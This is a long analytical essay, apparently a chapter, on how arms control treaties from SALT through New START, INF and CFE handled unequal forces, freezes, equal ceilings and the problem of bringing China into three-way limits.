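The two delegations could not agree on what counted as a "heavy" missile, so the Americans issued their own definition. The Americans also dropped their demand for a ban on mobile land-based launchers and said instead that they would regard any deployment of them as inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. The freeze was to last five years.

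### What offset the gap

American officials could accept fewer launchers because the United States was ahead in much of what the agreement left out. It had about three times as many long-range bombers as the Soviet Union. It had also begun to fit missiles with multiple warheads that could each hit a separate target (MIRVs), which the Soviet Union had not yet deployed. A Poseidon submarine missile could carry ten warheads, so a submarine with sixteen of these missiles could threaten 160 targets but counted as sixteen launchers.

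Geography also helped the United States. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (May 1972) argued that American submarines were quieter and spent more time within range of their targets, partly because they could use overseas bases. The United States also had aircraft in and around Europe that could reach Soviet territory, and Britain and France had their own nuclear forces.

The Soviet Union saw the submarine numbers as partial compensation for these advantages. Its chief negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, said that the United States and its NATO allies could together have up to 50 modern submarines with 800 tubes, and that if the allies built more, the Soviet Union could add a corresponding number. The American negotiator, Gerard Smith, rejected this reasoning. Semenov repeated the statement on the day of the signing and Smith rejected it again, so the two governments signed without agreeing on whether the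 numbers were compensation.

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who distrusted détente, complained that the agreement froze a 4-to-1 Soviet lead in missile payload, the total weight a side's missiles could carry. In *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger responded by comparing the freeze with having no agreement. The United States had no programme that would have added missiles or payload within five years, so it gave up nothing it had planned. The Soviet Union was still building, and Kissinger claimed that the agreement held it to about 25 fewer submarines than it could otherwise have built. He also claimed that the freeze would end just as the United States could begin adding its new Trident submarines.

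A critique in the archive of the National Institute for Public Policy (2022) objected that this comparison ignored how many weapons each side had when the talks began. The Soviet Union had built weapons quickly during the talks, and the freeze let it keep them. But Nixon could not undo that by 1972. He had to choose between a freeze and more Soviet building, so Kissinger's comparison was the right one, although it relied on a forecast from an official with a strong incentive to make the alternative look bad.

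The American lead in warheads was a weaker offset in the long run because the Soviet Union could catch up. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council* records a briefing on what the Soviet Union could do if it combined its larger payload with American technology. In theory, it could put 20 warheads on each of its largest missiles and six on each of the smaller ones, for about 12,000 in all. The briefer thought a force with fewer, more powerful warheads was more likely, but even that could eventually threaten the American silos. Jackson likewise argued that "You cannot freeze technology" (Congressional Record, 1972).

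### The Jackson amendment

Jackson proposed an amendment urging the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of "intercontinental strategic forces" than the Soviet Union. The Senate passed the amendment by 56 votes to 35 on 11 September 1972. Jackson did not try to defeat the agreement itself, which only two senators opposed.

Equality was hard to object to in principle, but Jackson kept changing what he meant by it. *The Jackson Amendment* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), by the historian Michael Krepon, collects examples. On 3 August Jackson asked for equal numbers of land-based and submarine missiles. On 11 August he wanted payload taken into account, and by 7 September he was including bombers. Depending on the definition, the Soviet Union led by about 650 missile launchers, by much less once bombers were counted, or by a wide margin in payload.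 Krepon believed the vagueness helped Jackson, who could later judge whether any new treaty had met the standard.

The word "intercontinental" was also important because it left out American aircraft in Europe and made no allowance for the British and French forces, which the Soviet Union most wanted to count.

### Equal totals at Vladivostok and in SALT II

President Ford and Brezhnev agreed on equal totals at Vladivostok in November 1974. Each country could have up to 2,400 intercontinental missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers combined, and could fit multiple warheads to up to 1,320 of its missiles. The Office of the Historian's *Aide-Mémoire* states the principle of "equality and equal security" and sets a term running through 1985.

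The total left out the forward-based aircraft in Europe and the British and French forces, which Firmage and Henry counted as a short-term American advantage. The Soviet Union in turn kept all its heavy missiles. The deal therefore resembled a trade of exclusions, although its headline numbers were equal.

The London treaty of 1930 had set an exchange rate between heavy and light cruisers, but at Vladivostok a bomber, a small missile and a very large missile each counted as one. This made the total easy to state, but negotiators then had to spend more than four years dealing separately with every weapon that fitted the category badly. In March 1977 President Carter proposed lower totals and a cut of about half in the Soviet heavy missiles. Moscow rejected the plan as a departure from Vladivostok.

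Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It kept the total of 2,400 and would have lowered it to 2,250 by the end of 1981. Three types of weapon needed rules of their own:

- **Heavy missiles.** The Soviet Union had 308 launchers for them and the United States had none. The treaty banned new ones, which preserved the Soviet monopoly, but it limited the largest Soviet missile to ten warheads when it could have carried more.
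- **The Backfire bomber.** American critics argued that this Soviet aircraft could reach the United States with refuelling or on a one-way flight. The Soviet Union said it was a medium-range bomber. The treaty left it out of the total, and in a separate assurance the Soviet Union promised not to give it intercontinental range or raise production above 30 a year.
- **Cruise missiles.** These small pilotless aircraft were an American strength. Bombers carrying long-range ones counted towards the 1,320 limit on multiple-warhead systems. A protocol barred both countries from deploying long-range versions on land or at sea, but only until the end of 1981.

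SALT II's equal limits did not settle the argument in Washington. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The United States and SALT* (1979), a supporter praised the treaty for ending the Soviet lead in numbers, while an opponent said that it "only appears to be equal" and failed Jackson's test. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote, which never took place. Both governments largely kept to the limits until 1986. That May, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, President Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on the SALT limits, because of Soviet violations and because it had never ratified SALT II.

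### Whether the freeze or the equal totals limited more

When they signed SALT II, the two governments exchanged counts of their launchers, which show what had happened since the freeze.

| Missile launchers | United States, 1972 | United States, 1979 | Soviet Union, 1972 | Soviet Union, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silos on land | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,618 | 1,398 |
| Submarine tubes | 656 | 656 | 740 | 950 |
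| Total | 1,710 | 1,710 | 2,358 | 2,348 |

The Soviet Union added 210 submarine tubes and retired 220 silos, much as the replacement rule required. Its total hardly changed in seven years, after rising quickly through the late 1960s. The freeze expired in October 1977, but both countries continued to observe it. The freeze probably restrained the Soviet Union, though nobody can be sure how much more the country would have built without it.

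The equal totals would have added modest cuts. With bombers included, the Soviet Union had 2,504 launchers in 1979 and the United States had 2,283. A ceiling of 2,250 would have required the Soviet Union to remove 254 and the United States 33. The original ceiling of 2,400 would have required the Soviet Union to remove 104 and let the United States add 117. According to the Ford Presidential Library, Ford had described the Vladivostok ceilings as well below the levels otherwise expected, but he was also comparing them with a forecast. Since the United States never ratified SALT II, the Soviet Union never had to come down to 2,250, and in practice the unequal freeze limited launchers more than the equal totals did.

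Neither arrangement did much to limit the number of warheads. By common estimates, the United States went from about 5,700 long-range warheads in 1972 to 9,000 or more in 1979, and the Soviet Union from about 2,500 to 5,000. Each had around 10,000 by the later 1980s. The Vladivostok terms would have permitted even more. A country could have had 14,280 by putting ten warheads on each of 1,320 missiles and one on each of its other 1,080 launchers. The main restraint on this growth was SALT II's limits on warheads per missile, which were separate from the equal totals.

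Multiple warheads also made striking first more tempting. Suppose each side had 1,000 silo-based missiles with ten warheads apiece, and destroying a silo took two warheads. Either side could in principle destroy all 1,000 of the other's missiles by firing 200 of its own. The two sides would be equal and within the Vladivostok ceilings, yet each would have more reason to fear the other than when every missile carried one warhead.

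### Equal limits on warheads, and their end

Later treaties limited warheads as well as launchers. START I, signed in 1991, allowed each country 6,000 warheads under its counting rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers. New START, signed in 2010, reduced the limits to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. American and Russian forces were by then close enough in size that equal ceilings did not require either country to give up a large lead. The other nuclear powers could stay outside these treaties because, as the Quincy Institute points out, their forces were too small to interfere with limits between the largest two.

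Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023 but said that Russia would respect the numerical limits (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). The United States accused Russia of breaking the inspection rules but never of exceeding the limits. Rose Gottemoeller, the treaty's chief American negotiator, told ABC News that the limits had restrained Russian deployments and that American intelligence could detect a breach without Russian cooperation (WHEE, *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*).

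In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called the offer a good idea, but the United States never formally answered it, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump then called the treaty "badly negotiated" and asked for a modernised replacement. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, saying that a treaty with only one nuclear power was no longer appropriate. He objected that it left out China's buildup and Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons.

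The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said both governments saw a need to start talks soon. Its spokesman, asked about a reported informal deal to observe the limits for six months, replied that any extension would have to be formal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Russia has since said it will stay within the old limits as long as the United States does, though neither country is legally obliged to.

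Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set no limits and, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), no timetable.

### Why China has refused

China's position depends on how far behind it is, which depends heavily on what one counts. The table combines launcher counts from *The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026) with estimates for January 2026 by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), as reported in NDTV's *India Adds More Nuclear Warheads* and LB.ua's *РФ і Китай нарощують ядерні арсенали* (2026).

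| | United States | Russia | China | China as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 | 17% |
| Deployed warheads | 1,770 | 1,796 | 34 | 2% |
| Deployed long-range missiles and bombers | 659 | 540 | 492 | 75% |

The American and Russian launcher figures date from September 2022, the last time the two countries exchanged them, and the Chinese figure is approximate. The American and Russian totals for deployed warheads exceed New START's limit of 1,550 because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, while SIPRI includes the weapons kept at bomber bases. China's deployed total is low because it is thought to store most of its warheads apart from its missiles.

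The choice of what to count matters far more here than it did with the unfinished battleships of 1921. China is a minor power by deployed warheads but nearly a peer by launchers. If it loaded every silo it has built, it would have about 642 launchers, almost the same number as the United States.

China is also still expanding its arsenal. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that it has about 600 warheads, with more in production, and the Pentagon expects it to have over 1,000 by 2030. SIPRI calculates that this would be only about a quarter of the American or Russian stockpile, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*. By 2030, though, China could have at least as many intercontinental missiles as either country.

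When New START expired, the Chinese foreign ministry said China would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage" (Tandon, 2026, *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*). Its spokesman called the request "neither fair nor reasonable" because the arsenals were on such different levels. China has long held that the two largest nuclear powers must make deep cuts first. Trump says that when Chinese officials are asked to stop building weapons, they ask whether the United States would give up 2,000. That would cut the US stockpile from 3,700 to 1,700, still 2.7 times China's. Trump told Reuters it was "very hard for somebody to say" they would give up half of 4,000 (The Straits Times, *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*).

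The principle happens to suit China's interests. China expects to be stronger in 2030 than it is now if there is no deal, so it has little reason to accept limits early. The Soviet Union similarly rejected President Johnson's proposal for a freeze on long-range weapons in 1964, when it was far behind, and accepted one in 1972, when it was ahead in launchers.

There are small signs that China's position is shifting. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) noted that Xi's statement at Shenzhen did not repeat the demand for deep cuts first, but one omission does not show that China has dropped the demand. After a single meeting in November 2023, China ended its last formal arms control talks with the United States, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

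### Limits for three unequal powers

In Brookings' *The limits of nuclear arithmetic in a tripolar age*, Nelson and O'Hanlon argue that equal ceilings for the United States, Russia and China lack "a stable resting point". They say the United States cannot accept limits that let Russia and China each match it, because the two are aligned and would together have twice as many weapons. They add that Russia and China would not accept a combined total below that of the United States, Britain and France.

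Suppose the United States insists on as many warheads as Russia and China combined, while Russia insists on as many as the United States. If the United States and Russia each have 1,550, China's limit has to be zero. The same is true at any other level the two share, because even one Chinese warhead would put the combined Russian and Chinese total above the American one.

The conclusion depends on the claim that the United States has to match Russia and China combined. If American weapons only need to survive an attack and hit back, the United States can have fewer than its two rivals combined. The claim is stronger if American planners want to be able to destroy their opponents' missiles, because every new Chinese silo is then another target. The claim also depends on Russia and China acting together. In 1922 Hughes let Britain and Japan have 60% more capital-ship tonnage between them than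 the United States, as part of the settlement that ended the Anglo-Japanese alliance. Three-way limits were possible then partly because the Americans no longer expected to fight both countries at once.

The United States and Russia also disagree about whose forces to count. Russia wants to include Britain's and France's, much as Semenov did in 1972, and the United States wants to include China's.

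A fixed ratio would at least reflect the inequality between the American, Russian and Chinese arsenals. At 5:5:3, if the United States and Russia were each allowed 1,550 deployed warheads, China could have 930. That is more than its entire current stockpile, so it would not have to stop building immediately. But the United States would still face 2,480 Russian and Chinese warheads, and China would have to sign a document ranking it below the other two, the kind of ranking Japan came to resent. A ratio based on current stockpiles would be closer to 6:7:1, which China would have even less reason to accept.

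A freeze would avoid the need to name a ratio, as it did in 1972. The Soviet Union was then building fastest and already had more launchers than the United States, so it could stop while it was ahead. China is now building fastest but has the smallest stockpile of the three. A freeze would prevent it from adding the roughly 380 warheads that the Pentagon expects it to add by 2030, while the United States and Russia would keep arsenals six or seven times larger. China would probably want something substantial in return.

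A treaty could also cap all warheads, including those in storage and those for shorter-range weapons. This would address DiNanno's complaint about Russia's shorter-range arsenal and prevent a country from keeping thousands of spare warheads ready to load onto its missiles. It would also be the hardest limit to verify, because countries can count silos by satellite, but inspectors would have to enter storage sites to count warheads. Lewis thinks that verifying deep cuts in warheads would require inspections beyond anything China has accepted. A small nuclear power also has more to lose than a large one by revealing where its weapons are.

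Lewis therefore proposes a common ceiling that all three countries already meet, so none would have to dismantle anything. Each president would pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers as long as the other two did. The governments could count these by satellite and would only need to list which systems they included. Lewis acknowledges that the old rules fit China awkwardly because they were not designed for hundreds of silos that may be empty. The pledge also would not stop China from adding warheads. It would be meant to gain time by keeping a Chinese buildup from prompting an American one and then a Russian one.

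The Brookings objection still applies to this proposal, because Russia and China could together have 1,400 launchers against 700 American ones. Washington might accept this in a pledge it could quickly abandon, but not in a treaty. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* says that China could find the ceiling acceptable, but that it might become unstable without formal verification. The SALT freeze lasted with only satellites to verify it, but it was easier to check because any new silo was a breach. Under a ceiling of 700, China could legally build more silos and say they were empty, and satellites can't easily show whether a closed silo contains a missile.

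Nelson and O'Hanlon would put openness ahead of numerical limits. They want the nuclear powers to exchange data, declare their plans, and agree on benchmarks that discourage large expansions without legally prohibiting them. This is closer to Lewis's pledge than their criticism of equal ceilings suggests, because both would be political commitments that leave room for some growth. The Arms Control Association's *The Three-Competitor Future* favors keeping verifiable limits between the United States and Russia first and bringing China in over the longer term. China would not have to accept a lower rank now, but Washington would have to limit itself while China's forces were still growing, which the Trump administration refused to do when New START expired.

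## Unequal cuts to reach an equal limit

Lewis's ceiling of 700 launchers would require no cuts, but a common ceiling set below what both sides have requires the larger side to cut more, by the full difference between them. In 1973, by Western estimates, the Warsaw Pact (the Soviet-led alliance) had 925,000 ground troops in Central Europe and NATO had 777,000. A ceiling of 700,000 would have required the Warsaw Pact to cut 225,000 troops and NATO to cut 77,000.

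The difference between those cuts is 148,000, the same as the original gap, at any ceiling below both forces. The ratio between them changes, however. At a ceiling of 700,000, the East gives up almost three soldiers for each Western one. At 400,000 it gives up 1.4, and at zero 1.2. A high ceiling can therefore look worse to the stronger side than a low one, because the weaker side reaches equality with such a small cut.

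The stronger side may also want its larger force for other reasons. Soviet divisions in Eastern Europe faced NATO, but they also kept allied governments obedient, as the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia had shown.

### The Vienna talks

The talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) opened in Vienna on 30 October 1973 and covered forces in West Germany, the Low Countries, East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia. Both alliances took part mainly for reasons other than reducing forces. *Negotiating European Security* (Brady, 1981) explains that the Nixon administration wanted an argument against senators who were pressing it to bring troops home. The Soviet Union took part because the West would otherwise not attend the wider conference on European security that Moscow wanted.

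Lellouche and Paolini (1989), in *Conventional forces and arms limitation in Europe*, recount that the East kept the word "balanced" out of the official title of the talks because it implied equal ceilings. The East proposed that each side withdraw 20,000 troops, then 5% of its forces, then another 10%, for a total of about 17%. By Western figures, this would have left the East with about 768,000 troops and the West with 645,000, the same ratio as before.

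NATO proposed the common ceiling of 700,000, which a CIA briefing described as a way to produce "equity of results". In the first phase, the Soviet Union would withdraw 68,000 troops with 1,700 tanks, and the United States 29,000 troops without their equipment. To make this more attractive, NATO offered in 1975 to remove 1,000 nuclear warheads as well. The East responded by asking for equal cuts in the aircraft and missiles that carried such warheads, and NATO dropped the offer in 1979.

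Soviet troops who withdrew could return by land, while Americans would have to cross the Atlantic, so some Western critics argued that a common ceiling at any level would favour the East. The East worried about West Germany, which supplied nearly half of NATO's troops in the area, and wanted a ceiling for each country as well as each alliance. NATO refused, because national ceilings would prevent one ally from making up for another's cuts. Bluth, who used archives that opened after the Cold War, finds that the East was trying to preserve its advantages while constraining West Germany.

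In June 1978 the East accepted the common ceiling of 700,000 ground troops, but only if the West accepted the East's count of its own troops. The East had declared 805,000, over 150,000 fewer than the West estimated. By the Eastern count, the ceiling would require nearly equal cuts of 105,000 troops for the East and 91,000 for the West. By the Western count, the East would have to cut more than 260,000. If the Western count was right and the East cut only 105,000, it would still have over 850,000 troops while claiming to have 700,000, and would keep most of its lead despite having agreed to an equal limit.

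Different definitions may explain part of the discrepancy. The West counted everyone in army uniform as ground troops, according to Brady, while the East counted people by the job they did. The West asked for figures on individual divisions to find the source of the discrepancy. The East refused, saying that the West was using the issue to learn how Eastern forces were organised.

Inspectors could have made the starting figures less important by counting the troops who remained after the cuts. The East at first said satellites were enough, but satellites can't count soldiers in barracks. In 1982 the British minister Douglas Hurd told Parliament that, after 307 plenary meetings, data and verification were still blocking progress (Hansard, *Vienna Conference Disarmament*).

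Both sides kept proposing smaller first withdrawals. In December 1985 the West stopped insisting that the two sides agree on troop data beforehand, and proposed withdrawing 11,500 Soviet and 5,000 American troops. In February 1986 the East offered 11,500 and 6,500. The proposals differed by only 1,500 American troops, but the West also wanted 30 inspections a year and permanent checkpoints to count troops entering the area. The Soviet delegation called the Western demands exorbitant. The talks ended in February 1989 without an agreement, after more than 450 sessions.

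### The INF Treaty

The treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) began with a proposal that looked even more lopsided. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile three-warhead missile that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO decided in December 1979 to deploy 572 American missiles from 1983 unless talks removed the need for them. These would be 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles, which could reach Soviet territory within minutes, and 464 slower cruise missiles.

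In November 1981 President Reagan offered the "zero option". The United States would cancel its planned missile deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s and the older missiles they were replacing. The limit would be zero for both sides, but only the Soviet Union had missiles to destroy under the proposal. It refused to give up existing missiles in exchange for the cancellation of American ones that might never be deployed. Some American officials expected and preferred this refusal because it would clear the way for the American deployment.

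The two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise of their own in July 1982 while walking in the woods near Geneva. Each country could have 75 launchers in Europe. Each American launcher would carry four single-warhead cruise missiles, for a total of 300 warheads, and each Soviet launcher would carry one SS-20 with three warheads, for a total of 225. In return for having more warheads, the United States would give up the Pershing II, the weapon Moscow feared most. The Soviet Union would also freeze its SS-20s in Asia at 90. Washington objected to giving up its fast missiles while the Soviet Union kept some, and Moscow rejected the formula too.

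British and French missiles were another obstacle. In December 1982, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov offered to reduce the SS-20s in Europe to 162, the combined number of British and French missiles, if the United States deployed none. Moscow could call this equality between East and West. The United States replied that it could not bargain over the forces of independent countries, and that the offer would leave the Soviet Union with missiles of this type and the United States with none. In 1972, Semenov had also argued for counting the allied forces, and the United States had refused.

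The first American missiles arrived in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out. When talks resumed in 1985, each side offered to let the other keep some missiles. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks* (1986), a paper hostile to the Soviet position, describes an American proposal for 140 launchers each in Europe. Moscow would have allowed the United States 100 cruise missiles while matching its own SS-20s to the British and French total. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, dropped the demand to count British and French forces but still tied any agreement to limits on American missile defence. He removed that condition in February 1987 and accepted a worldwide limit of zero in July.

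The treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including those with conventional warheads. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) lists what each country destroyed by type, which gives these totals by range:

| Missiles destroyed | Soviet Union | United States | Difference |
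|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate range (1,000 to 5,500 km) | 889 | 677 | 212 |
| Shorter range (500 to 1,000 km) | 957 | 169 | 788 |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 | 1,000 |

Almost four-fifths of the difference came from the shorter-range missiles, which the original zero option had not covered. These included 239 SS-23s, although the Soviet military maintained that the SS-23's range was below 500 kilometres. The trade looks even more unequal when measured in warheads. The Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit* put the total on the missiles to be removed at 1,939 warheads, of which only 364 were on the American Pershing IIs and cruise missiles it listed.

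A limit of zero avoided some of the problems that had defeated the Vienna talks. Neither side could keep an advantage by disputing how many missiles remained, since any remaining missile would be a violation. Each country also let inspectors watch missiles being destroyed, visit former bases at short notice, and live outside a former missile factory to check vehicles as they left. Both could accept zero partly because they had thousands of long-range warheads that could hit the same targets.

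### The CFE Treaty

New talks on conventional forces in Europe (CFE) opened in Vienna in March 1989. They covered the area from the Atlantic to the Urals and counted weapons instead of soldiers, which made the totals easier to check. NATO proposed ceilings for tanks, artillery and armoured troop carriers at about 95% of its own holdings, so it would have to cut very little. According to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks*, American officials said Moscow had already accepted the idea of correcting asymmetries. In May, NATO in turn agreed to include combat aircraft and helicopters, which it had wanted to leave for later.

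Twenty-two countries signed the treaty on 19 November 1990. The declarations they exchanged that day, as recorded by the Federation of American Scientists, show how far each group's holdings exceeded the common ceilings.

| | Ceiling for each group | NATO held | East held | NATO above ceiling | East above ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 25,091 | 33,191 | 5,091 | 13,191 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 34,453 | 42,949 | 4,453 | 12,949 |
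| Artillery | 20,000 | 20,620 | 26,953 | 620 | 6,953 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,939 | 8,372 | 0 | 1,572 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,736 | 1,701 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 78,800 | 87,839 | 113,166 | 10,164 | 34,665 |

The East had 77% of the weapons above the ceilings, and NATO could add 861 combat aircraft. NATO members had to make somewhat larger cuts than the table suggests, with tank cuts totaling 5,949, for example, because some countries had more than their national share while others had less. Some of NATO's surplus came from East Germany, whose weapons Germany had inherited when it unified six weeks earlier.

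The treaty also settled the Vienna dispute over national ceilings with a compromise. Each alliance divided its total among its members, but no country could have more than 13,300 tanks, about two-thirds of an alliance's total. The Soviet Union had declared 20,694 tanks.

These declarations understate the change because they came after the Soviet Union had moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, outside the treaty area. It moved some as part of cuts it had already announced or withdrawals it had promised its allies, and others so that the army would not have to destroy them. According to a Senate committee report in the Federation of American Scientists' *The CFE Treaty*, officials had once predicted the Soviet Union would have to destroy about 100,000 weapons, but the final requirement was about 23,000. After Western protests, Moscow promised to destroy or convert another 14,500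 beyond the Urals, without inspections.

Russia's holdings within the treaty area fell from 42,692 weapons in July 1992 to 25,261 in November 1995, a drop of 41%. NATO's holdings fell by 27,372 over the same period, and Germany accounted for half of that, according to Federation of American Scientists figures.

### Why Moscow changed its position

The Soviet position on conventional forces changed under Gorbachev, but not immediately after he took office in March 1985. In February 1986 his delegation in Vienna was still resisting inspections, and that June the Warsaw Pact again proposed proportional cuts. Lellouche and Paolini date the first move towards common ceilings to February 1987, when Gorbachev said he was prepared to eliminate each side's superiority in particular weapons.

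By July 1988 the Soviet military had also stopped defending its old figures. The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting* records the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, telling his allies that the Pact had about 30,000 more tanks than NATO. He wanted the published data to be exact because Western intelligence already knew the figures to within about 1,000 tanks. "We can no longer hide anything," he said. His remarks are better evidence than a speech because the meeting was private. Yazov still thought the two sides were roughly balanced overall, because NATO had better tanks and more aircraft.

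The Warsaw Pact published its figures in January 1989 and claimed "rough parity" with NATO. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data* reports American objections that the comparison included navies and American forces with missions outside Europe. But the Pact's own figures showed it had 59,470 tanks to NATO's 30,690, so it could no longer say that equal tank cuts would preserve equality.

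Economic strain gave Gorbachev a reason to cut the army, which was much more expensive than the INF missiles. It doesn't explain why he accepted a common ceiling, since large proportional cuts would have saved money too. It also explains the timing poorly on its own, because the Soviet economy had been struggling for years before 1985. Strain probably mattered because Gorbachev wanted to spend the savings on reform and needed better relations with the West to do so safely.

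NATO's missile deployment explains more about the INF Treaty. It gave the Soviet Union something to gain from a limit of zero that it had not had in 1981, the removal of Pershing IIs from Germany. But when the deployment began in 1983, the Soviet Union immediately left the talks, and it accepted the trade only under a new leader. ECFR's *Under the gun* argues that Europe has to rearm before Russia will take arms control seriously again. The INF case gives this some support, but CFE gives less, because NATO never came close to matching the Soviet Union in tanks. Bluth does find that Soviet military leaders thought the conventional balance was shifting towards the West in the 1980s, which would have made the extra tanks seem less valuable to them.

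Gorbachev announced unilateral cuts at the United Nations in December 1988, three months before the CFE talks began. They included 500,000 troops, 10,000 tanks in Europe and, as the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* noted, the withdrawal of six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. These cuts show that he was willing to reduce the Soviet lead without getting anything in return. But the treaty went much further, since removing 10,000 tanks would have left the Pact with about 49,000.

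Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in late 1989, while the treaty was still being negotiated, and the new governments asked Soviet troops to leave. The encyclopedia article *CFE Treaty* says such steep Soviet reductions would have been inconceivable if the Cold War had not been close to ending. By 1990 Moscow was losing the allies and bases that had made its superiority useful. The treaty's main effect was probably to make the retreat orderly, verifiable and hard to reverse.

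### How often the stronger side gives ground

*Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025) includes a study, conducted with Jordan Becker, of whether 29 European agreements from 1919 to 2015 reduced the stronger party's relative strength. Twenty-two did not, and kept the existing military balance or front line. The other seven did, but none made the stronger party the weaker one. It accepted parity in three of them: the Washington Naval Treaty (where Britain accepted equality with the United States), the INF Treaty and the CFE Treaty.

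Lippert and Becker tested three conditions: whether the stronger party expected a stable international order, whether it thought the existing balance was dangerous, and whether it was short of resources. Four agreements met all three conditions, the Belfast Agreement of 1998 and the three that led to parity, and all four changed the balance. Shortage of resources seems to have mattered most. By the study's coding, the stronger party made concessions in five of the nine cases where it faced a shortage, and in two of the 20 where it did not.

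The pattern fits the Soviet case, but it is modest evidence about causes. The researchers judged many of the conditions from historical accounts, already knowing how each negotiation had ended, and their predictions still failed in six cases. They also included only signed agreements, so MBFR is missing and the study can't show how often the same conditions led to no agreement. The study also doesn't cover whether agreements that change the balance last longer, though Lippert examines the conditions for success separately in *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* (2024).

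### How the treaties ended

The INF Treaty lasted more than three decades. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a prohibited range, and later identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia said the missile's range was below 500 kilometres and accused the United States of placing launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019. Russia said it would not deploy such missiles first, but in August 2025 it announced that it no longer felt bound by that promise.

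The alleged violation was the official reason for the American withdrawal, but both countries had also complained that the treaty did not bind others. Putin objected in 2007 that many other countries had missiles that Russia could not. American officials pointed to China, most of whose land-based missiles fell within the banned ranges. The limit of zero was equal for the two countries, but it left both with fewer of these missiles than any third country that built them.

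The CFE Treaty had a different problem, because its ceilings applied to two groups of countries and one of the groups disappeared. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, before the treaty came into force, and then the Soviet Union broke up. Its successor states divided the Soviet allowance among themselves in 1992. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999 but still counted towards the Eastern ceiling. The treaty's ceilings stayed equal even though the alliances they were meant to balance no longer were. *Conventional Arms Control* (Lunn 2013) concludes that collective ceilings lost their basis once there were no longer two opposing alliances.

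The first serious dispute was over the flanks, the northern and southern edges of the area the treaty covered. The treaty set lower limits there to stop the Soviet Union from moving forces out of Central Europe and massing them against Norway or Turkey. Russia could have only 700 tanks in active units across its Leningrad and North Caucasus military districts. But Russia was no longer mainly concerned with Central Europe, and in December 1994 it went to war in Chechnya, inside the southern flank. It was over the limits when they took full effect in November 1995. In May 1996 the other parties agreed to take several Russian regions out of the flank zone and give Russia three more years to comply.

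In 1999 the parties signed an adapted treaty that replaced the bloc ceilings with limits for each country. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised at the summit where the treaty was signed. Russia ratified the adapted treaty in 2004, but it never came into force. Putin suspended Russia's participation in the original treaty in December 2007, citing NATO's enlargement and its members' failure to ratify the adapted version. Russia formally withdrew on 7 November 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and NATO's members responded by suspending the treaty.

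## Trades between different weapons and with other concessions

The INF and CFE treaties applied the same limits to the same weapons on both sides. Such limits are less useful to rivals who fear different weapons. Russia and China, for instance, worry most about American missile defences and precise conventional weapons, while the United States worries most about Russian and Chinese nuclear forces. Each side could give up something the other fears, but they would have to agree on how much of one weapon is worth how much of another.

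### When a trade can help both sides

Suppose A gives up x units of its weapon and B gives up y units of a different one. Each party loses an amount c for every unit it gives up and gains an amount g for every unit the other gives up. A is better off if gA × y is greater than cA × x. B is better off if gB × x is greater than cB × y. Together these conditions set a lower and an upper bound on the exchange rate, y/x:

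cA / gA < y/x < gB / cB

There is room between the bounds only if the product of the two gains, gA × gB, is greater than the product of the two losses, cA × cB.

| Example | cA | gA | cB | gB | Product of gains | Product of losses | Rates that help both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each weapon alarms the rival more than it helps its owner | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 0.67 to 1.5 |
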